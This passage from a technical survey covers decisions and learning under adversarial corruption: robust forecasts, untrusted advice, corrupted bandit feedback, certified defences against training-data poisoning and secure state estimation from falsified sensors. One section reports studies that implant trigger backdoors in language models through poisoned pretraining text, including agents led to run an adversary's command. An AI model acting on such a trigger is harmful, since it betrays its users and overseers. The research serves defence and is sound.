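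If more is learned later about the forecast's accuracy, the same decision gives guarantees at several levels of probability. If the error turns out to be at most 10 megawatts on 95% of days and at most 25 on 99.9%, the cost is at most €130,000 with probability 95% and at most €145,000 with probability 99.9%. Kurtz and van Parys point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires assessments at three levels of probability, whereas an ordinary robust decision is designed for one.

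GARO also partly addresses the earlier problem of an unknown corrupted fraction. The operator first computes a robust estimate, with its error margin, for each of several candidate fractions. The set for a given fraction then contains every value that lies within the margin of the estimate for that fraction and within the margins of the estimates for all larger ones. If the loss is the distance from the truth, the error of GARO's answer is at most about twice the margin for the true fraction, though the operator still does not know which margin that is. The bound also includes small adjustments for the number and spacing of the candidates.

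### Untrusted advice

Many decisions have to be made one step at a time, without knowing what comes next. The standard measure of an algorithm that makes them is its competitive ratio, the largest possible ratio between its cost and the cost of the best plan in hindsight. If the algorithm also receives advice, for example from a machine-learning model, its consistency is the competitive ratio when the advice is correct, and its robustness is the competitive ratio when the advice may be anything, even deliberately misleading.

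Suppose a plant needs a backup generator for an unknown number of days. It can hire one for €1,000 a day or buy one for €10,000. Without a forecast, a good rule is to hire for ten days and then buy. In the worst case, the plant stops needing the generator just after buying it and has paid €20,000, twice what it would have paid by buying at the start.

Now suppose a model predicts whether the plant will need the generator for more than ten days. If the prediction is yes, the plant hires for five days and then buys. If it is no, the plant hires for 20 days before buying. When the prediction is correct, the plant pays at most €15,000 instead of €10,000, a ratio of 1.5. When it is wrong, the ratio can reach 3, because the plant may pay €15,000 instead of €5,000 for a generator it needed for only five days, or €30,000 instead of €10,000 for one it needed for longer than 20.

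No fixed rule can improve one of these ratios without making the other worse. To keep the ratio at or below 1.5 when a prediction of long use is correct, the plant must buy within five days. If the need ends right after it buys, it will have paid at least three times the lowest possible cost. To lower the first ratio to 1.1, the plant must buy after one day and risk a ratio of 11 if the prediction is wrong. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) proves lower bounds of this kind for this problem, known as ski rental, and for scheduling.

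The trade-off is harsher for buying energy at changing prices when the bill also depends on peak use. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026) proves that the product of the consistency and robustness ratios is at least κ/12, where κ measures how far the highest price exceeds the lowest after allowing for the peak charge. It also proves that no algorithm without advice can guarantee a ratio below √(κ/12), which is 5 when κ = 300. For that κ, an algorithm that stays within 10% of the best cost when the advice is good may pay at least 22.7 times the best cost when the advice is bad. An algorithm that keeps its robustness ratio at 5 cannot guarantee a ratio below 5 even with perfect advice.

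The proof compares two price histories that begin identically and come with the same advice to buy everything early. In one, the advice is optimal, so a consistent algorithm must buy a lot early. In the other, the advice is wrong and those early purchases are a costly mistake.

Designers can choose how heavily to rely on the advice. *Online Conversion with Switching Costs* (2023) sets this with a single parameter. At one extreme, the consistency and robustness ratios both equal the best ratio possible without advice. At the other, correct advice leads to the best possible result, but the robustness bound is roughly the ratio of the highest to the lowest price. The battery-control method in *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) adjusts how heavily it relies on the advice at every step. It simulates both a robust policy and the advised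 one, and acts as much like the robust policy as it can while still guaranteeing the chosen consistency.

*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (2021) applies the same two criteria to controllers that receive untrusted predictions. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys further uses. It also covers guarantees that depend on the size of the prediction error, which are more informative when predictions are neither perfect nor useless.

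A competitive ratio limits the total cost, but not what happens at any particular moment. If a battery must always hold enough charge to shut down a reactor, that minimum has to be a separate constraint that the algorithm satisfies whatever advice it receives.

### Learning from corrupted feedback

Sometimes there is no forecast, and the only way to find a good action is to try several. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses one of K options in each of T rounds and observes a reward between 0 and 1. Each option has a fixed average reward. The regret is the difference between the best option's average reward and the chosen option's, summed over all rounds.

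In 2018 Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced a version of the bandit problem in which an adversary can falsify some of the observed rewards. The corruption budget C is the total amount by which the adversary can change the rewards over all rounds. If each reward can change by at most 1, C = 50 lets the adversary change 50 rewards by the full amount, or more rewards by smaller amounts.

A simple method shows how C enters the regret when the learner knows it:

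1. Try all remaining options equally often.
2. After m tries of an option, compute its average observed reward. The true average is probably within about √(log T/m) + C/m of it. The first term covers chance, and the second covers the adversary, who can shift a sum of m rewards by at most C.
3. Discard an option once the top of its range is below the bottom of another option's range.

Suppose an option is worse than the best one by Δ. The method discards it when both error terms are well below Δ, which takes on the order of log T/Δ² + C/Δ tries. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so the option contributes about log T/Δ + C in total. With ten options, Δ = 0.1, a million rounds and C = 50, the total regret is about 1,700, ignoring constants. Always choosing an inferior option would give a regret of 100,000. Lykouris and colleagues also gave a method for unknown C, but its regret grows faster with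 C.

In the worst case, regret must grow with C. Suppose one of two options, A or B, always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The adversary can make every reward look like 0 for the first C rounds. During those rounds the learner cannot tell whether A or B is better, so in one of the two cases its regret is at least C/2 on average. If the adversary can falsify a fixed fraction of all rounds, C grows in proportion to T, and the learner still loses a constant amount per round on average, much like the error floors for a single dataset.

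Bayesian optimisation extends this to settings that vary continuously, such as the temperature and flow rate of a reactor. It usually fits a Gaussian process, a model that predicts the result of each setting x with a standard deviation σ(x), which is large where observations are few. If the measurement noise has standard deviation s, false feedback can shift the prediction at x by at most Cσ(x)/s. A learner who knows C can widen every error margin by this amount. The extra regret is then at most of the order of C√(Tg), where g measures how much T observations can reveal about the unknown function. This bound multiplies C by a factor that grows with T, whereas the simple bandit method only adds C for each inferior option.

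Low regret does not make any single action safe. If a wrong valve setting causes an explosion and counts as a loss of 1, a regret bound of 1,700 allows 1,700 explosions. The method above even requires the learner to try every bad option many times. A single false reading adds little to the regret bound, but it could make a dangerous setting look safe.

Safe learning therefore needs a separate rule, such as choosing only settings whose safety margin is still positive after subtracting both error terms. If C = 5 and the learner has tried a setting 100 times, false feedback can raise its average measured margin by up to 0.05, so the learner must subtract at least that much. An untried setting has no measurements, so to show in advance that it is safe, the learner needs other knowledge, such as a physical model or a limit on how much the result can change between neighbouring settings.

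### Decisions based on reports

Other decisions depend on a few reports, such as several inspectors' opinions on whether a pressure vessel is safe to start. In *Provably Robust Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Sources of Information*, Muller, Wang and Sun (2020) judge a decision rule by the probability that it gives the right answer whatever the malicious sources report. In a later paper, *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information*, Wang, Muller and Sun call a rule ε-robust if this probability is at least 1 − ε.

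The analysis assumes that honest sources always report the right answer, while malicious ones know the decision rule and may report anything. The corruption budget is a probability for each possible group of honest sources, rather than a fixed number of sources. This avoids a problem with ordinary weighted voting, which relies on how often each source has been right. Under weighted voting, an attacker can tell the truth for years to gain influence, then lie when it matters.

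Wang and colleagues prove that a rule can guarantee the right answer for two different groups of honest sources only if the groups share a member. Otherwise the two groups could give opposite reports, and the two-scenario argument applies. Conversely, if every two groups in a collection share a member, some rule works for all of them. The best rule therefore works for the most probable collection of overlapping groups.

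Suppose three inspectors are honest with probabilities of 80%, 70% and 60%, independently of one another. A majority vote is certain to be right if at least two are honest, which happens with a probability of 78.8%. Following the first inspector alone guarantees an 80% probability of being right, and no rule can guarantee more. If each inspector were honest with a probability of 80%, a majority vote would guarantee 89.6%.

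These probabilities are too low for most safety-critical decisions. If sources are independent and each is honest with a probability of 90%, a decision-maker needs 23 of them to reduce the chance of a wrong majority below one in a million. Independence is also a strong assumption. If the second and third of the 80% inspectors use the same software and an attacker always compromises both or neither, the guarantee of a majority vote falls from 89.6% to 80%, the same as for one inspector.

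Wang and colleagues propose a rule called Most Probable Realisation, which finds the most probable group of honest sources that could have produced the reports and accepts what they report. They prove that this rule is optimal for independent sources. When attackers can compromise sources together, finding the best rule is NP-hard in general, and Most Probable Realisation may not be optimal. In one of their examples, it guarantees a 50% chance of the right answer, while following a single source guarantees 60%.

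The criterion counts both kinds of mistake equally, although starting a dangerous vessel is usually much worse than leaving a safe one idle. With the three original inspectors, a plant could instead start the vessel only if all three report it is safe. It would then start a dangerous vessel only if all three were malicious, which has a probability of 2.4%. But a single malicious inspector could keep a safe vessel idle, and the probability that at least one is malicious is 66.4%.

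## Can a neural network be certified against poisoned training data?

The training theorems in earlier sections limit the size of a gradient or an average loss. Sever, for example, guarantees only that training stops where the average loss is nearly flat. Many neural networks can meet that condition and still give different predictions for a particular patient or reactor state.

Even a tight bound on the average loss does not guarantee any single prediction, because the remaining errors may all fall on one rare state. Backdoors are even harder to rule out with such a bound. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or mark, and then does what the adversary chose. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary data, the backdoor adds nothing to the average loss.

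### What a certificate states

Each certificate covers the prediction for one input. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A prediction is certified stable if no permitted change to the training data would alter it, and certified correct if no such change would make it wrong. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases whose predictions are certified correct.

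An operator can compute a certificate from data that may already be corrupted. Suppose the certificate shows that replacing up to ten records, in any way, would leave a prediction unchanged. If an adversary has replaced at most ten, restoring the originals is itself such a replacement, so the clean data would have given the same prediction. Unlike the theorems in earlier sections, this argument assumes nothing about the distribution of the honest data. But a stable prediction can still be wrong, for instance if the honest data contain too few similar cases.

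### Partition and vote

The simplest certificates come from training many models and counting their votes. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe a method of this kind by Levine and Feizi:

1. Assign each training record to one of N parts by a fixed rule, such as a hash (a number computed from the record's content).
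2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Return the label that most models choose.

Suppose a plant divides its records into 100 parts and trains one model on each. For a certain reactor state, 70 models vote "dangerous", 20 vote "safe" and 10 vote "sensor fault". Inserting or deleting one record changes one part, and so at most one model. At worst, that model switches from "dangerous" to "safe", which reduces the lead of 50 votes by two. After 24 such changes, "dangerous" still leads by 46 votes to 44, but a 25th could produce a tie. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to stay the same if up to 24 records are inserted or deleted.

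A replacement counts as two changes because it deletes one record and inserts another. The new record has different content, so the hash may assign it to a different part, and two models may change. The prediction therefore survives only 12 replacements. If the rule used each record's position in the file instead, a replacement would affect only one part, but an insertion at the top of the file could move every later record to a different part.

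This argument works for models of any type and size, as long as training on an unchanged part always gives the same model. But the budget is small. If the plant has 100,000 records, a budget of 24 is only 0.024% of them. More parts allow a larger budget but leave each model with less data. Levine and Feizi used 3,000 models for MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, so each model had an average of 20 images. Even a unanimous vote would then withstand at most 1,499 false labels, or 2.5% of the dataset.

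### Random samples and noise

Bagging trains each model on a random sample of k records instead of a fixed part. Only models whose sample contains a corrupted record can change. If the adversary replaces m of the n records, and the two leading labels have vote shares p₁ and p₂, Rose and Oprea show that the prediction is certified if

1 − (1 − m/n)^k < (p₁ − p₂)/2.

The left-hand side is the probability that a sample contains a corrupted record. With vote shares of 70% and 20%, 60,000 images and samples of 100, the prediction stays the same after up to 172 replacements. With samples of 1,000 images, that number falls to 17. Each replacement counts only once because the new record takes the old one's place in the list.

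Training a model on every possible sample is impractical, so the operator estimates the vote shares from a limited number of random samples. The certificates therefore hold only with a certain probability, at least 99.9% for a whole test set in Rose and Oprea's experiments.

The bagging certificate assumes that a single corrupted record gives the adversary full control of a model. This is too pessimistic if the adversary can alter images only slightly, for example to avoid being noticed. Random noise can then hide most of the alteration. An earlier method by Weber and colleagues added noise to the whole training set without sampling from it, but the noise it needs grows with the square root of the number of altered images and soon makes the images unrecognisable.

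Rose and Oprea combine sampling with noise. Their adversary can alter a limited number of training examples but cannot insert or delete any. They separately specify how far each training image can change, whether its label can change, and how far the test image can change. The adversary can use the change to the test image to add a backdoor trigger.

Sampling and noise turn each dataset into a probability distribution over noisy samples. An f-divergence measures the difference between two distributions. Rose and Oprea bound this difference for a sample with a given number of corrupted images, then average the bound over how many such images a random sample is likely to contain. If the resulting bound is small enough, no permitted corruption can reverse the vote.

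Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the adversary can move each image by a distance of at most 1. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change all 784 pixels by 0.036 each. A single corrupted image in a sample can then change the probability of any vote by at most 68 percentage points, compared with 100 without noise. With the same vote shares and samples of 100 images, the certificate would cover at least 250 altered images instead of 172. In practice, the noise also makes the models less accurate, which reduces the lead. In Rose and Oprea's tests on MNIST, the advantage over plain bagging had almost disappeared at a distance of 2.

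The experiments used 10,000 small networks for each digit task and 1,000 networks of 20 layers for each task with colour photographs. One task was to tell ones from sevens, with 13,007 training images. When the adversary could alter the test image and 2% of the training images (about 260), certified accuracy was still above 45%. With noise alone, the certificates were worthless above 0.5%. When the adversary could also change labels but not the test image, adding random errors to the labels extended the certificates to 3.5% of the training images. The label errors helped only on tasks with two classes. Without corruption, plain bagging was always more accurate than the methods that added noise.

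### Bounds on every training trajectory

Abstract Gradient Training needs only one model. For each parameter, it keeps an interval containing every value the parameter could have reached under any permitted corruption. At each training step, it computes the possible range of every example's gradient, assumes the worst for the permitted number of corrupted examples, and widens the intervals accordingly. After training, these intervals give a range for each class's score. A prediction is certified stable if the predicted class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class.

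Suppose each gradient lies between −1 and 1, and an adversary controls 10 of the 1,000 examples in each batch. The adversary can then shift the average gradient by at most 0.02. With a step size of 0.1, this widens each parameter's interval by up to 0.002 on each side per step, or up to 1 after 500 steps. The gradients of the clean examples add uncertainty too, because they depend on parameters that are uncertain. The bounds are therefore tighter with large batches and short training.

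The intervals are also too wide because the method assumes the worst case for every parameter at once, even though there may be no single corruption that causes all of them. Sosnin and colleagues measured this effect on a model with ten parameters and 128 training points, one of which could have a false label. The intervals had a total width of 340, compared with 15 when each parameter's range was calculated exactly. The exact calculation took 54 minutes, while the interval method took two seconds.

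On MNIST with false labels, Levine and Feizi's vote gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training at every budget tested. But training its 3,000 models took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

Sosnin and colleagues also tested their method on retinal scans, which a small network had to classify as normal or abnormal. They first trained the network without any images of drusen, a type of deposit under the retina. They then retrained only its last layer, using batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed drusen. With fewer than 600 false labels per batch, the certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy, so retraining was guaranteed to improve it. If the adversary could instead alter the images, changing about 500 of them by slightly more than 0.02 per pixel was enough to remove this guarantee. The certificates assume that the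 original network's training data were clean.

### Exact certification

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, calculate the harm of the worst possible attack exactly instead of only bounding it. They write the choice of corrupted examples, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Some of its variables must be whole numbers, such as a variable that is 1 if the adversary corrupts a certain example and 0 if not. The solver tracks the most harmful attack it has found and an upper limit on the harm any attack could do. When that attack's harm equals the limit, the result is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

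The method leaves ordinary training unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but so far it works only for tiny problems. All the experiments used a model with a single linear layer. With 100 training points, the solver found the exact answer within an hour only for up to five false labels. The number of ways to choose the mislabelled points rises from about 75 million for five to about 1.2 billion for six. Faster methods such as Abstract Gradient Training gave a certified accuracy of 0% on all the datasets in these experiments. Both approaches certify only one training run, with fixed initial parameters and a fixed order of examples.

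| | Partition and vote (Rose and Oprea) | Sampling with noise (Rose and Oprea) | Abstract Gradient Training (Sosnin and colleagues) | Exact certification (Sosnin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary may alter | Any records, including by insertion and deletion | Training examples and the test input, within set distances | Training examples, within set distances or completely | Training examples, within set distances or completely |
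| Corruption budget | Fewer parts than half the lead in votes | 2% of the images of ones and sevens | Fewer than 600 false labels per batch of 6,000 retinal scans | Up to 5 false labels among 100 |
| Honest inputs | No assumption | No assumption | No assumption, except clean data for the original network | No assumption |
| Remaining error | None: the prediction stays the same | Certified accuracy above 45%, with 99.9% confidence | Certified accuracy above that of the original network | Exact worst-case accuracy |
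| Model tested | 3,000 networks | 10,000 small networks | Last layer of a small network | One linear layer |
| Loss of accuracy | Each model learns from one part of the data | Small samples and noise | Limits on the size of gradients | None |

### A near-constant number of documents

Large language models are many orders of magnitude bigger than these examples. They first learn from enormous amounts of public text, a stage called pretraining, and anyone can publish text that may end up in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text an adversary would need. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

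Souly and colleagues normally trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. To separate the effects of model size and amount of data, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They repeated every run with three random seeds and compared the models' output with and without the trigger.

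In these runs, 100 poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The models still wrote normally without the trigger. In a separate experiment, an existing model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The same was true of later training on examples of how to respond to users, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

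A fixed percentage is therefore a poor safety standard. Suppose a filter guarantees that at most one token in a million comes from an adversary. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that allows about 155 poisoned documents of the length used in the study, fewer than the 250 that worked. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the same filter allows about 6,000. If 250 documents are still enough at that scale, the guarantee does not rule out this attack.

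A certificate based on votes covers a number of inserted documents rather than a percentage of the training data, but it would require much smaller models. To survive 250 inserted documents, a prediction needs a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models. Each would learn from about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

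Gibberish is a simple behaviour to implant, and Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the further training that turns a model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the adversary's command at least once in 32 attempts. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the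 middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The backdoor had no visible effect on the models' general abilities.

When the trigger was instead a rare string of characters, the success rate at the same level of poisoning was 20.0% in a single run of the largest model. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the rate was only 1.4%, even though this was ten times as many documents as in Souly and colleagues' study. This suggests that more complex behaviour may need more poison. But Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text in every run, so their results cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text matters.

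Larger models are not always more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used false contributions to public discussions to make models favour one answer over another. After further training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The two studies differ in the implanted behaviour and the later training, so it is not clear why model size had opposite effects.

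The percentage of poisoned data remains useful for measuring general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), the damage to the models' performance on clean text grew roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction. The exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. The paper proves that if the loss depends smoothly enough on the poisoned fraction, the damage should normally grow with the square of that fraction, so halving the fraction would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents show that this rule is unreliable for language models.

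### Corrupted preferences

Developers also train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers, and a reward model learns to give the better one a higher score. A common assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)),

where g is the difference between the two scores. Suppose many people compare the same two answers independently, and an adversary then replaces a fraction α of their judgements. The observed share q who prefer A can differ from p by at most α, apart from chance. The true difference in scores therefore lies between ln((q − α)/(1 − q + α)) and ln((q + α)/(1 − q − α)), as long as both fractions are positive.

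If 5% of the judgements may be false and 90% prefer A, the difference is between 1.7 and 2.9, so A is certainly better. If only 54% prefer A, either answer could be better. If at least 95% prefer A, the difference has no upper limit.

This guarantee needs a limit on how many judgements the adversary controls for each pair of answers. An adversary who controls 1% of the judgements in a dataset of 100,000 might control all 1,000 judgements about drug overdoses. The reward model would then have no honest data on that subject. It could still learn from honest judgements on other subjects, but only if the same preferences apply to overdoses.

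### Are very large models impossible to secure?

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that models cannot be both highly accurate and provably secure. They reason that high accuracy seems to require memorising huge datasets from very different users, some of them fake, and that lower bounds on learning from such data rule out strong guarantees. The bounds for joint training in earlier sections support this argument, because the unavoidable error grows with the differences between honest participants. The limits of voting also support it, because voting would replace a model of 13 billion parameters with hundreds of tiny ones.

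But these lower bounds apply to a developer who must rely on the untrusted data alone. Developers can also use trusted data, record who supplied each document, and examine the model after training. Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage because they can inspect the data and the model after the adversary has chosen the poisoned documents. None of these measures provides a certificate, and a backdoor may remain hidden if nobody tries the trigger.

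A system can also be safer than the model inside it. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, limiting its permissions and asking a person to confirm risky actions. If the agent has no permission to download and run programs, a backdoor that makes it try causes little harm. Preventing harm this way is much harder when the dangerous output is a wrong diagnosis, because checking it requires knowing the right one.

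## When can a control system recover the truth from falsified measurements?

The readings in a control system constrain one another because they all come from one machine that obeys known physical laws. This makes some false readings easy to find, but others can go unnoticed and do harm. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, cite an experiment in which spoofed signals from a vehicle's own sensors triggered its braking system.

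### State and observability

The state of a system is the set of numbers that determines how it will behave next, apart from any outside influence. For a trolley rolling freely along a rail, these are its position and speed. Engineers often use a linear model:

x(t + 1) = Ax(t), yᵢ(t) = Cᵢx(t) + eᵢ(t).

Here x is the state, the matrix A describes how x changes from one time step to the next, and yᵢ is the reading of sensor i. Without noise, eᵢ is zero unless the reading is falsified, in which case it can take any value. Control commands add a known term, which can be subtracted.

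A system is observable if its readings over time determine its state. Suppose a trolley's position sensor reads 10 metres and, a second later, 12 metres. The trolley started at 10 metres and is moving at 2 metres per second, so this one sensor is enough. A speed sensor alone is not enough, because it reads 2 metres per second wherever the trolley is. A system is θ-sparse observable if it remains observable after the removal of any θ sensors.

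The theorems below allow an adversary to falsify up to f of the n sensors. The adversary may know the state, the model and the defence, but cannot change which sensors it falsifies. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) calls this restriction realistic when gaining control of a sensor takes much longer than computing the state.

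### The parallel with error-correcting codes

Suppose liquid flows steadily through a uniform pipe with five pressure gauges, one kilometre apart. The pressure falls by the same amount in every kilometre, so the state consists of two numbers, the pressure at the inlet and the drop per kilometre. Any two gauges determine both numbers, so the system is 3-sparse observable.

| | 0 km | 1 km | 2 km | 3 km | 4 km |
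|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A: 60 bar, falling by 2 bar per km | 60 | 58 | 56 | 54 | 52 |
| State B: 60 bar, falling by 5 bar per km | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Readings received | 60 | 58 | 56 | 45 | 40 |

The readings in the bottom row fit state A if the last two gauges are false, and state B if the second and third are. If up to two gauges may be false, the operator cannot tell which state is true.

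With one false gauge, the operator could still recover the true state, because it would match the other four gauges, while any other state could match at most one honest gauge and the false one. With three false gauges, the operator could still tell that something was wrong, because the two honest gauges fit only the true state and the false readings would not fit it. With four, the adversary could make all five gauges agree on a wrong state.

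Error-correcting codes, which protect digital messages against transmission errors, work the same way. They add redundancy so that any two valid messages differ in many symbols. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) treats each sensor's record over time as one symbol. If a system is θ-sparse observable, the records for two different states differ in at least θ + 1 sensors. An operator can therefore detect up to θ falsified sensors and correct any number below (θ + 1)/2. For the pipe, θ is 3, so the operator can detect up to three falsified sensors and correct one.

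### The exact limit

Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) state the general condition in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*. Without noise, one can recover the state despite f falsified sensors if and only if the system is 2f-sparse observable. This condition is the counterpart of 2f-redundancy in joint training. It requires more than 2f sensors, so fewer than half may be falsified.

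Fawzi and colleagues prove an equivalent version: every difference between two states must show up in more than 2f sensors. If a difference shows up in only 2f, the adversary can falsify half of those sensors in one scenario and the other half in the other, as in the pipe example. They also prove that if a control law based on the readings stabilises the system whatever the falsified sensors report, the state can be recovered from those readings, so the same limit applies to control. Operators can sometimes raise the limit by adding feedback that changes how the system responds to its own state.

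An adversary may also falsify the commands that reach motors and valves. Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019), in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, prove that the state can be recovered despite f false sensors out of n and r false actuators if and only if any n − 2f sensors are enough to determine it when any 2r actuators receive unknown commands. Fewer than half of the sensors can be false, as before, but some systems allow recovery even when every actuator is false, because false commands change the real state and uncorrupted sensors can detect the change.

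For nonlinear systems, *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (Chong, Sandberg and Hespanha, 2020) gives a condition that is sufficient but may not be necessary. If up to f of the n sensors are corrupted, the condition requires that more than half the sensors be uncorrupted and that every group of at least n − 2f sensors have an estimator whose error stays bounded whenever the false signals are bounded. The paper applies this to voltage monitoring in a local power network, where false readings could raise a false alarm and lead operators to intervene needlessly.

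### Noise and the search for honest sensors

Noise makes even uncorrupted sensors give conflicting readings, so a conflict no longer proves that a sensor is corrupted. Mishra and colleagues assume that at most f of the n sensors are corrupted and test groups of n − f. For each group, they run a Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a state from noisy readings, and check over a long period whether the readings differ from its predictions by more than noise would explain. They then estimate the state from a group that passes. This group may include corrupted sensors, but at least n − 2f of its sensors are uncorrupted, which is enough to determine the state. Corrupted readings that pass the check therefore cannot add much error to the estimate on average.

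With high probability, the resulting average squared error is at most slightly above what the least informative group of n − f honest sensors would give. No method can guarantee a lower error, because the adversary can make the falsified sensors always report zero, leaving only the other sensors to provide information even if we know which ones are false. For three equally precise sensors that track one randomly drifting quantity, losing one raises the average squared error by at most 50%.

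This guarantee, too, limits only the average error. If it allows an average excess squared error of 0.01 over 10,000 readings, the estimate could still be off by about 10 units at a single moment.

| | Exact recovery (Mao and colleagues) | Noisy readings (Mishra and colleagues) | False commands as well (Showkatbakhsh and colleagues) | Nonlinear systems (Chong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
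| What the adversary may alter | All readings of the falsified sensors | The same, but without foreseeing future noise | Readings of some sensors and commands to some actuators | All readings of the falsified sensors |
| Corruption budget | f of n sensors | f of n sensors | f sensors and r actuators | f of n sensors, with f below n/2 |
| Honest inputs | No noise; any n − 2f sensors determine the state | Normal noise; any n − 2f sensors determine the state | No noise; any n − 2f sensors determine the state despite 2r unknown commands | No noise; a robust estimator for every group of at least n − 2f sensors |
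| Remaining error | None | Average squared error close to that of the worst group of n − f honest sensors, with high probability | None, possibly after a delay | Shrinks to zero over time |

As in joint training, the number of groups soon becomes too large to search. If 5 of 15 sensors are false, there are already 3,003 groups. Mishra and colleagues shorten the search with a logic solver that uses each failed group to rule out others. With 15 sensors, this was about ten times as fast as trying every group.

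Mao and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast for every system. Even checking whether a system is 2f-sparse observable is intractable in general, so the operator of a large system may be unable to verify that the guarantee applies.

Recovery is easier in many systems because their state splits into parts that grow, shrink or oscillate at different rates, each corresponding to an eigenvalue of A. If at least 2f + 1 sensors can each determine a given part on their own, a majority vote among them gives its true value. Mao and colleagues prove that this quick method works whenever recovery is possible, provided each eigenvalue has only one independent eigenvector. The pipe does not meet this condition because its two unknowns both stay constant, so no single gauge can separate them however long it records.

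### Can the state be recovered when most sensors are false?

*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, calls the limit of one half too conservative. It argues that f-sparse observability is enough, even if half or more of the sensors are false, because the set of false sensors does not change over time. But the set does not change in the pipe example either. The operator still does not know which gauges are false, and the two explanations treat different gauges as false.

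The paper proves that, under f-sparse observability, the true state is on a finite list, with one candidate for each possible set of false sensors. This agrees with Tan and colleagues, who state that a 2f-sparse observable system has one possible state, an f-sparse observable system has finitely many, and a system with even less redundancy may have infinitely many.

Choosing the true state from the list requires further conditions. The paper's first method requires (f + 1)-sparse observability. It computes the state from every group of n − f − 1 sensors and looks for a value that occurs repeatedly. In the paper's example, four of six sensors are false, and each sensor's record is enough on its own to compute the state. The two accurate sensors agree and the four false ones all give different answers, so the method finds the true state. If two of the false sensors had agreed with each other,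 there would have been a tie, and if all four had agreed, the method would have chosen the wrong state.

The second method drops candidates whose movement violates the system's equations. It fails if the adversary makes the false sensors follow a path that is wrong but physically possible. The paper describes both kinds of coordination as very hard because they require exact knowledge of the system. That may be a fair assumption about random faults or a poorly informed attacker, but in the worst-case theorems the adversary may know everything.

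The paper also shows that its voting method always succeeds when more than half of the groups consist entirely of honest sensors. This can happen only if more than half of the sensors are honest, so the condition does not relax the limit of one half.

As with the lists of candidate answers described earlier, a controller need not identify the true state if some action is safe in every candidate state. Tan and colleagues count an action as safe if the safety margin shrinks by no more than a fixed fraction at each step. Suppose the pressure at the far end of the pipe must stay above 35 bar, and the margin is 17 bar in state A and 5 bar in state B. If the margin may shrink by at most 20% per step, the operator can lower the pressure by 1 bar, which is within the limit in both states.

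Listing every possible state can take exponential time, so Tan and colleagues also give a faster method that replaces the exact safety condition with a stricter one, which may rule out some safe actions. Sometimes no action is safe for every possible state, as with the insulin doses in the earlier example.

### False data in power grids

The control centre of a power grid estimates the voltages throughout the grid from measurements such as the power flowing through each line. In a common linear approximation, the measurements are z = Hx plus noise. The state x consists of the voltage angles at the grid's nodes, which describe how far the alternating voltages are out of step, and H contains the grid equations. Least-squares estimation chooses the x that minimises

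Σ (zᵢ − Hᵢx)²/σᵢ²,

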